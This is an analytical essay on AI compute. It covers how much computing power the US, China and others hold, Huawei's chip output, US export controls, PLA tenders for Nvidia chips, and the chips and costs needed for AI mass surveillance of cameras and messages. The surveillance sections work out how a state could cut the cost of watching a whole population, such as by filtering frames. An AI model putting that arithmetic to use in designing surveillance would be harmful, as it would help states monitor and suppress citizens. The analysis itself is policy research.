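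Counting chips can be a misleading way to compare countries' computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. Well over half of China's total were chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. In Epoch's newer data, the ratio of computing power is about seven to one.

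The 96% in the table is easy to misread because it groups compute capacity by who designed the chips, not who holds them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* states that American firms "accounted for 96 percent of total compute capacity", made up of 67% for Nvidia, 18% for Google and 11% for Amazon. Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies, so an Nvidia chip in a Beijing data centre counts towards the American 96%. The figure is useful for judging Washington's influence over future sales, but it doesn't show who can use the chips now.

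Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but they rent much of it out. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will use about 30% of the computing power added in 2026, most of it in data centres that other companies own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that computing power located in one country may be used from another, because many of the systems in its database are available over the internet.

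### What China makes for itself

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and about one-seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

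Huawei's rivals, such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, also design AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces. If that share holds in 2026, the rivals together would add about 220,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000.

Fabrication limits how good each chip can be. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Heffernan cites an estimate from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that only 26% of SMIC's chips at this level work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

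Waste explains why Huawei shrank the two processor dies, or pieces of silicon, in its newest chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−defect density × die area).

Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer. With the higher yield, this would give Huawei more than three times as many working dies per wafer at 400 square millimetres as at 665, though each would do less computation.

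Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce a replacement. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers CXMT devotes to high-bandwidth memory to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

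Epoch groups Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 by the type and source of their memory. Half (750,000) use a slower type that CXMT already makes in quantity. The rest use high-bandwidth memory, which comes from the remaining stockpile or 2025 smuggling for 430,000 chips, from new smuggling for 80,000, and from Chinese production for only 240,000. Comparisons with Nvidia differ by a factor of about fifty depending on which chips are counted and in what unit.

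| Measure of Huawei's 2026 output | Amount | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, by number | 1.5 million | 25% |
| All chips, by computing power | 880,000 H100-equivalents | under 4% |
| Only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, by computing power | about 120,000 H100-equivalents | about 0.5% |
| The same chips, by speed of memory | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 1.4% |

All four rows come from the same model, so commentators who quote different rows may not disagree. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is close to Epoch's figure for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, though it seems incompatible with a share of almost 4%. Memory speed matters for running language models because they have to read their parameters again for each token they write.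 China is therefore less far behind in running models than the comparison of raw arithmetic speed suggests.

CSIS's and Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output are harder to reconcile. CSIS projected that Huawei would make 1.9 million chips over 2024 and 2025, while Epoch estimates 800,000 for 2025. Both can be right only if Huawei made 1.1 million in 2024, more than in 2025, even though its production was at an earlier stage. Epoch's estimate is more credible because it is based on the supplies Huawei had for making chips.

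Forecasts for 2028 also differ. Epoch expects Huawei to reach about one million H100-equivalents that year if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Patel expects China to add 5 to 10 gigawatts of domestic chips, which would be between 1.4 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the power consumption Epoch estimates for Horinger's buildings. Some of the gap arises because Patel includes Huawei's rivals and Epoch leaves out chips with slower memory. The rest probably reflects different expectations about how fast SMIC and CXMT can expand.

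China's output could rise steeply after that. Patel thinks China could reasonably be expected to add 50 gigawatts of chips in 2029, including some foreign ones. If most were domestic, they would do only the work of about 20 gigawatts of American chips. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. CSIS mentions claims that Huawei would reach volume production with its own EUV machines by 2027, but Epoch doubts that China will have such machines before 2030. For the rest of the decade, China seems likely to produce far fewer chips than its companies want, though still more each year than most countries own.

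### Stock against flow

A government that wants computing power for its police or army can use chips that are already running as well as new ones, and finished capacity changes hands quickly. According to Patel, most computing power is under contract long before anyone builds it, but SpaceX built first and then rented finished capacity to competitors at two to three times the usual price. The competitors paid that much because they would otherwise have had to wait for capacity.

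Suppose that country A has 100,000 accelerators in commercial data centres, each equal to an H100, and country B has none. Each government wants 5,000. Government A needs 5% of the chips already on its territory. It can rent them or, if the law allows, order the operators to hand them over, and start using them within days. Copying a one-terabyte model to the data centre over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. With 5,000 chips, the government could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in three weeks.

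Government B has to order chips, find electricity and put up a building. If it builds as quickly as Huawei does at Horinger, it will have its 5,000 chips in two years. Meanwhile, A's companies keep buying chips, and if their stock grows at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, the same 5% of it will give A far more chips by the time B starts.

| Time | Country A's total stock | A's 5% | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
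| First week | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| After one year | 330,000 | 16,500 | 0 |
| After two years | 1,090,000 | 54,000 | 5,000 |

A would pay about $88 million a year for 5,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, or perhaps $180 million to $280 million if it had to outbid other customers as SpaceX's tenants did. B would spend almost $400 million, at Horinger's cost per H100-equivalent, before it could run anything.

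An embargo at the start would stop B completely, while A would lose the growth but keep its 5,000 chips. Restrictions on new supply are therefore much weaker against a government whose companies have already bought chips, and every year of purchases before an embargo makes the embargo weaker.

Existing chip stocks are large enough that diverting a small share would matter. If about 72% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford counts are in the United States, then 5% of the American stock is about 600,000, or two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. China's 10% share comes to 1.7 million, while Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total implies about 2 million. Diverting 5% of China's stock would yield 85,000 to 100,000, slightly more than the whole of Horinger.

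A government cannot necessarily use the chips on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes countries where firms have their headquarters from countries where the work takes place, and concludes that neither connection alone establishes government control. A government may lack the legal power to requisition servers, the owner may be able to lock them from abroad, or the operators' staff may refuse to cooperate. China and the United States have fewer of these problems than most countries because their own companies own much of the computing power on their territory.

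### States with few chips

Countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022. That share includes Europe, Japan, India and Malaysia as well as Russia, Iran and the Gulf states.

Figures for the Gulf need care because announced projects are much larger than finished ones. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts, lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents for the United Arab Emirates and over 7 million for Saudi Arabia. Together these exceed the world's stock, so the figures either include planned chips or are wrong. Voronoi also lists only about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s. If about 188,000 chips are installed, the Emirates could still divert 5% of them, or 9,400, although foreign companies may own many of the installed chips and could withhold future deliveries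 in response.

Russia's and Iran's AI chip holdings are too small or too well hidden to stand out in world statistics, but they can still be useful. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 are about one eight-thousandth of the world's stock, and either country could own several clusters of that size without noticeably changing estimates of the total. Either country would find it very hard to add tens of thousands more chips while cloud companies are buying most of the supply.

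Renting chips abroad avoids the wait for a data center to be built, but the chips stay in another country. A ministry can hide its identity behind a front company, but it has to send its data to a foreign operator, who can close the account. American law may soon make renting harder. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to restricted chips that foreigners use over the internet.

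## What export controls have done to military access to chips

The United States restricts chip sales to China largely to hold back China's military, but the military's known orders are tiny compared with the total sales that the restrictions limit. The controls have made American chips harder and more expensive for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to buy. The PLA still tries to buy them, and procurement records suggest that it sometimes succeeds.

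In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's A100 and restricted the tools for making chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia sold China weaker versions, the A800 and H800, until BIS blocked those sales too in October 2023. BIS widened the controls again in December 2024, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. On July 14 a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia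 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on November 17 that it was no longer shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. Two days later, a new BIS rule extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the end of 2026 the licensing route for H200s still exists, but Nvidia is not using it.

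### Why so few H200s reached China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for an export licence. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. The buyer must screen its customers so that a banned organisation cannot use the chips over the internet. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

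Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China's government also has to let the chips in, and it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing had admitted the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter, according to Reuters reports cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

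The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $18 billion, whereas $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may have been unsold stock, or the figure may be too high. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back about a third as much computing power as China already had. If China's computing power grew at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would take about three months to add that much.

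Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, a trade that Beijing was already limiting. Jacob Feldgoise of the policy centre CSET said China had largely refused to accept H200s even before the halt (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia has not explained its decision or said whether it is permanent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that Washington needs no further restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales to China (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

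Renting chips may matter more than buying them under licence. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed this limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

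The investment bank Jefferies forecast that these changes might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would have earned in a year from licensed sales to China at the autumn rate. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips. Both could be right, since a rule can deprive Chinese companies of much computing power without reducing Nvidia's total revenue.

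### What the military asks for

Most public evidence about military buyers comes from tenders, in which a PLA unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Buyers came from every major branch of the PLA, and the study links them to 374 suppliers.

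The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the American government's list of restricted buyers since 2015, awarded the largest contract, worth about $55 million, to a Chinese distributor for a cluster of 474 servers. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for servers with A100-class chips and required that they run a common password-cracking program. The PLA's logistics force agreed to spend up to $2.8 million on rented machine-hours. Renting involves no shipment to the military that customs officers could intercept. At $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would keep about 160 chips running for a year.

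WireScreen also found that the controls caused some tenders to fail, left suppliers short, and led units to buy increasingly through intermediaries. John Costello, who wrote the study, concludes that controls "raised the cost of acquisition at every stage" but that the supply networks adapted. Costello does not claim that Nvidia knew about the purchases.

WireScreen has a commercial interest in this result because it sells data on more than 20 million Chinese businesses, and a study in which military buyers obtain chips through ordinary-looking companies is good advertising. This does not make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to scrutinize the word "acquiring" in the title. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 records more cautiously, as cases in which the PLA "sought" chips.

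CSET, which has no data business to promote, published *China's Military AI Wish List* in February 2026. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips. They left most chip purchases for later work. In April, McFaul and Bresnick gave some first results from that work in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They refer to hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, and promise a fuller study.

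In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to infrared sensors and in the electromagnetic spectrum, using two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The larger model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Two chips can hold the model, so sixteen are enough to run several copies or to fine-tune it. Training DeepSeek-V3 on sixteen H100s would take about 18 years.

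PLA units also tried to rent computing power. In July 2024 one sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia A100s or older V100s. A core is only a small part of a processor, so this is far less than 10 million chip-hours. Other tenders were for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, command groups of unmanned vehicles and prepare propaganda. A unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network where soldiers practise attacks.

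Chinese universities are another route to restricted chips. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS argues that these institutions used their academic status to justify the imports and to obscure ties to military and intelligence bodies.

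### What tenders can and cannot show

The laboratory that requested sixteen H100s may have received all, some or none of them. The $55 million contract is better evidence because a supplier accepted it, but it does not prove that the servers arrived with the specified chips or that anyone used them for military work. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

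The records could understate military demand because the PLA does not publish its classified purchases, or overstate it because a unit whose first tender fails may publish another for the same chips. WireScreen's totals also include purchases that were legal for most Chinese customers at the time. All 70 records for the A800 date from the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could sell it in China, and the count for the A100 begins before the October 2022 ban.

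The kinds of chip in the records also don't show how well the controls worked. The A100 appears three times as often as the H100, its faster successor. Controls may have pushed the PLA towards older chips, which are easier to find second-hand. But the A100 was also on sale for longer before the ban, costs less, and is good enough for many small projects.

Other researchers cannot easily check CSET's examples, because the tenders are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues omit citations to them due to their sensitivity. The team used a language model to help find and translate the tenders, then reviewed a large subset by hand.

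The biggest gap in the evidence is what the PLA would have bought without controls, which nobody can observe. It might have ordered ten times as many American chips, or the same number and paid less. Failed tenders are the best sign that controls prevented some purchases, but tenders also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a low budget. Even when controls did prevent a purchase, it may not have mattered much if the project was mainly held back by a lack of data or engineers.

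### How small the known orders are

Servers of this kind usually hold four or eight accelerators. The contract for 474 nodes comes to $116,000 a node, enough for just under four chips at C4ADS's average price. Each node could have eight if the chips were older and cheaper. The table compares the known orders with a frontier training cluster of 200,000 chips and shows how long each would take to train DeepSeek-V3, assuming chips as fast as DeepSeek's. A100s would take about three times as long.

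| Order | Chips | Share of a 200,000-chip cluster | Time to train DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory's request, May 2025 | 16 | 0.008% | 18 years |
| University purchases that C4ADS found | 56 | 0.03% | 5 years |
| Machine-hours rented by the logistics force | about 160 for a year | 0.08% | 22 months |
| 474-node cluster, four chips a node | 1,896 | 0.9% | 8 weeks |
| 474-node cluster, eight chips a node | 3,792 | 1.9% | 4 weeks |

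Most of these orders are for running or adjusting models that somebody else trained. The 474-node cluster, however, could have trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 within a few months even with A100s, though a model the size of Grok 4 would have taken at least ten years.

As a rough estimate, if each of WireScreen's 540 records was a separate order for sixteen chips and all of them succeeded, the orders would total 8,640 chips. Adding the large cluster, at eight chips a node, brings the total to about 12,400. That is 6% of one frontier cluster, spread over seven years, and less than 1% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents in China. If secret orders were ten times as large as the public ones, the two together would still be about 8% of China's stock.

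A limit on China's total supply does little to restrict a buyer as small as the military. If controls had cut the stock by nine-tenths, to 170,000, the 12,400 chips would be about 7% of what was left. A government that put its army first could still provide all of them, and civilian companies would bear almost the whole shortage. The rule on H200s limits total supply in this way, by letting Nvidia send China half as many as it ships to US customers. The 750-chip threshold for renting abroad also does little to restrict small buyers, since a customer who needs sixteen chips is far below it.

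Higher prices also hurt large buyers much more than small ones. If smuggling doubled the price of an H100, the laboratory would pay an extra $480,000 for its sixteen chips, which an army can easily afford. A company that wanted 100,000 would pay an extra $3 billion. Delay could be a bigger problem for the PLA than price, because many of its AI projects have short deadlines and a failed tender can use up much of the time.

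Other American rules forbid sales to military users in any quantity, so they are better suited to stopping small orders. To enforce them, however, officials have to discover who the real user is. C4ADS found that restricted chips are often hidden in large orders covering many products and vendors. An internet company with 10,000 legally imported H200s could lend sixteen to a PLA laboratory without anyone abroad noticing, even if it had promised to screen its customers.

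Far more chips are also smuggled into China than the military is known to have ordered. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, which implies roughly 570,000 of the country's 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 46 times the generous estimate of the PLA's total. If American officials had stopped nine-tenths of that smuggling, the remaining tenth would still have been more than four times the PLA's total. China would have lost about 30% of its computing power, and most of that loss would have fallen on civilian companies.

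### Whether slowing civilian laboratories slows the military

Supporters of controls can reasonably answer the argument about small orders by pointing out that the PLA requests DeepSeek and Qwen in its tenders, and the companies behind those models need large numbers of chips. According to McFaul and Bresnick, companies rather than the government develop China's most capable models, so slowing those companies should eventually slow the army. The November rule partly targets this link between the companies and the army. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence when a foreign data centre trains models for Chinese companies above the threshold.

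How long export controls delay a laboratory depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose controls leave a laboratory with a third of the chips it would otherwise have. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the laboratory reaches each capability about a year late. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the delay is about three months. For a laboratory with a tenth of the chips, the delay is about two years at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one. Models would reach the PLA late by roughly the same amount while the controls lasted.

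A year's delay would matter for the cyber range in Anhui but barely affect translation or document search. The PLA could also use an open-weight model from another country if Chinese ones fell too far behind. Even strict controls cannot make the PLA's software worse than it is today, because it can keep the models it has.

DeepSeek-V3 complicates the arguments both for and against stricter chip controls. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so stricter rules in 2022 might have delayed a model that the PLA now wants. But DeepSeek needed only 2,048 of them. Preventing that run would have required keeping almost every large cluster out of China, which is much harder than keeping China's total computing power below America's.

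Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, rejected the idea that his chips help the PLA. In remarks that McFaul and Bresnick quote, he said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. He had an obvious interest in saying so. PLA units ask for Nvidia's chips by name in the tenders, which is hard to reconcile with his first claim.

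Huang's second claim is more plausible, at least for hardware. Roughly 25,000 of Huawei's best chips could replace the generous total of 12,400, and Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. The PLA may prefer Nvidia because researchers already know how to use its software. That preference could weaken because many tenders already require domestic technology and Beijing is pressing its AI companies to use fewer foreign chips. Huang's remarks do not cover the civilian laboratories, though, and some of the models the PLA requests were trained on Nvidia's chips.

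### Whether controls speed up China's own industry

Huang also argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market in China, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions. If Huang is right, controls deprive American companies of a market today and leave the PLA with a supplier that Washington cannot influence.

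The H200 case weakens this argument. In 2026 Washington offered to allow sales of the chip to China, and Beijing turned most of them away. China's government seems willing to protect Huawei's market whether or not Washington restricts sales. Beijing may have decided not to depend on American chips because of four years of controls, in which case lifting the controls now would not reverse that decision.

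A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but a ban on advanced chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei's manufacturers to meet that demand. Arguing for tighter controls in testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year. A shortage of that size holds back China's civilian laboratories, but Huawei could still supply the army first.

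### Weapons due before 2030

Some sceptics argue that controls come too late to affect weapons entering service before 2030. Engineers have already designed most of those weapons and chosen their electronics, which rarely include anything as powerful as an H100. The sceptics are probably right about missiles, ships and aircraft.

The argument is less convincing for software. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among their 9,000 tenders, although such purchases might well be classified. They did find decision-support tools, surveillance systems and cyber projects, many of them due within months. A unit that cannot get the chips for such a project may have to do without it this year. For the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s for its infrared models, a delay of several months might make no difference, because research like that could take years to influence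 a weapon.

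## What mass surveillance needs in computing and human review

A police force that has obtained a model still has to run it on every image or message it wants checked, and staff have to deal with the results. The army orders researchers have found are small because most are for narrow projects. Watching a whole population is a much bigger job, and a chip shortage seems more likely to affect it than any other use of AI.

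In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who later interviewed Dylan Patel about chip supply, estimated what it would cost to have an AI model look through every camera in a large country. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. The model would then have to read

100 million cameras × 0.1 frames a second × 1,000 tokens = 10 billion tokens a second.

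That comes to about 3.15×10^17 tokens a year and would cost roughly $31.5 billion. Dwarkesh Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year, which would soon make the cost trivial.

His price is realistic for 2026. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that can read images at $0.08 per million tokens. Doubleword, which sells access to open models, charges $0.16 for a somewhat larger one if the customer needs immediate answers and $0.05 if the customer can wait a day. At Doubleword's prices, processing the camera footage would cost $50 billion or $16 billion a year, respectively. The cheaper service would be fast enough to identify who attended a meeting the day before, but too slow to help break up a meeting in progress.

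The estimate leaves out the cost of the text the model writes. OpenRouter charges $0.50 per million tokens written, about six times its price for tokens read. A ten-token note on each frame would add $1.6 billion a year, and a 100-token description would add $16 billion. Police would presumably ask for descriptions only of frames that interest them.

### Converting the estimate into chips

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The number of chips needed is therefore

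chips = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ useful operations per second per chip.

Suppose the model uses 10 billion parameters per token and each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier training examples. The cameras would then need 500,000 accelerators running continuously. That is nearly a third of China's stock, about 4% of America's, and far more than most governments could get at any price.

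Text takes much less computing to process. If each of 100 million people produces 10,000 tokens of messages a day (roughly 7,500 words), the model has to process about 11.6 million tokens a second. The same formula gives about 600 chips, less than a third of the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

| Task | Tokens per second | Accelerators | Yearly cost at $0.10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
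| 100 million cameras, one frame a second | 100 billion | 5 million | $315 billion |
| 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 10 billion | 500,000 | $31.5 billion |
| The same cameras, with 1% of frames going to the model | 100 million | 5,000 | $315 million |
| Messages of 100 million people | 11.6 million | 600 | $37 million |

These figures depend on the assumed model and chip speed. With a model of 3 billion active parameters, like the one Doubleword sells, the cameras would need 150,000 chips instead of 500,000. A state that relied on Huawei's best chip would need about twice as many chips as one using H100s. Utilisation could also be lower than in training, particularly if the model generates long outputs.

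The chip count implies a lower cost than sellers' prices do. At the assumed speed, one chip reads 20,000 tokens a second, or 72 million an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, reading a million tokens costs less than $0.03, and 500,000 chips would cost about $9 billion a year rather than $31.5 billion. Sellers need a margin and cannot keep every chip busy, which may account for the difference. A government with a constant stream of images could keep its chips busier than most sellers can. But it would first have to find the chips, and building data centres for them at Horinger's cost would take about $40 billion.

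Almost any government that can import or smuggle a modest cluster can get the 600 chips needed for text, but getting the messages is harder. A ministry can read what passes through a cooperative domestic platform, but no number of chips will let it read properly encrypted messages without breaking into phones.

### Why nobody needs to read every frame

Most frames show an empty corridor, a parked car or the same street as ten seconds earlier. A small detector can discard these and pass on only frames that show, say, a large crowd or a face on a watchlist. If it passes on 1% of frames, the large model needs 5,000 chips instead of 500,000, and its yearly cost falls to $315 million.

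The detector must process every frame, but it takes much less computing power to run. If it needs 10 billion operations per frame, all 100 million cameras require 10^17 operations a second, or 250 chips. Small networks often use big chips inefficiently, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the detector would need 2,500 chips, bringing the total to 7,500. Cameras with their own processors could run the detector without a data centre.

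Filtering also reduces network traffic. If 100 million cameras each sent a 100-kilobyte frame every ten seconds, the government would need a network that could carry a terabyte every second. Sending only 1% of frames cuts this to 10 gigabytes a second, but only if the filter runs in or near the cameras. Cameras that belong to shops, landlords and households are often on separate systems, and connecting those could take longer than buying a few thousand chips.

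But the detector finds only what someone has set it to look for. A filter for crowds will miss three organisers meeting on a bench. The police can partly get round this by storing the footage and searching it later. Six hours of video from 1,000 cameras around a protest, sampled at one frame every ten seconds, would come to 2.16 million frames, or 2.16 billion tokens. Reading all of them would cost $216 and take one accelerator 30 hours.

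A chip shortage can prevent a government from continuously running a capable model on all the surveillance data it collects, but does very little to stop it from investigating a particular protest, street or person.

### How fast the price of running models falls

If prices fell tenfold each year, Dwarkesh Patel's figure, the full $31.5 billion bill would drop to $3.2 billion in the second year and $315 million in the third. Published estimates of how fast prices fall vary enormously, partly because researchers measure different things.

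Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on a test. It kept each model that was cheaper than every earlier model with at least that score, then fitted a trend to the prices. Using data up to February 2025, it found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median rose to 200-fold when it used only prices from January 2024 onwards. Epoch was right to doubt that the fastest falls would last, because at 900-fold a year the bill for watching 100 million cameras in the third year would be $39,000, not much more than the price of one accelerator. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at thirteenfold a year.

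Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole test, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use to reason. For the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The rate varied across score levels, from about 31-fold a year for the strongest group of models to 1.7-fold for the weakest.

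*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the posted prices of cheap models, not adjusted for quality, halve every 1.1 years. The trend fits the data poorly, explaining only about a fifth of the variation in price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest price decline among the estimates that adjust for quality. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model and estimated that the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable methods gave 29% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

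| Estimate | Yearly fall | Second-year cost | Third-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median to early 2025 | 50-fold | $630 million | $13 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | $2.4 billion | $190 million |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 10-fold | $3.2 billion | $315 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | $3.2 to $6.3 billion | $315 million to $1.3 billion |
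| Du, cheap models | 1.9-fold | $17 billion | $9 billion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, weakest models | 1.7-fold | $19 billion | $11 billion |
| Zhu, main estimate | 1.7-fold | $19 billion | $11 billion |

Any choice of row for cameras is partly a guess, because none of these studies measures the price of reading images. A ministry would buy the cheapest model that works, which is closer to what Epoch measured than to Zhu's average over the whole market. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two capability levels, and their prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year.

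The lower rows seem more plausible to me because the model in Dwarkesh Patel's estimate is already small and cheap. Prices fall fastest when a capability is new and only a huge model has it, since developers can then shrink the model. In Epoch's data, the price of matching GPT-3's score on a test of general knowledge fell 300-fold in the two years to December 2023, from $60 to $0.20 per million tokens, but only another threefold in the next ten months. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens when it came out in February 2025, the same price that Dwarkesh Patel used more than a year later. Buyers in 2026 get a better model for that price, but camera operators who were satisfied with the old one don't save any money.

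So processing every frame is more likely to cost around $10 billion in the third year than $300 million. A government that wants to start soon has little reason to wait for prices to fall, since a filter that discards 99% of frames immediately saves as much as two years of tenfold annual price cuts.

### What police forces run today

The systems police use now mostly do narrower jobs than the one Dwarkesh Patel describes. Besides the American plate readers and Russia's Sfera, Sania and colleagues trace the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which Chinese police use to combine data on residents of Xinjiang. Police spending on chips for such systems is harder to establish than the army's orders, and Sania and colleagues warn that public information on covert systems is incomplete. It is easier to estimate how much computing the tasks require.

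Take number plates. If reading one takes 10 billion operations, a single accelerator could read a billion plates in about seven hours.

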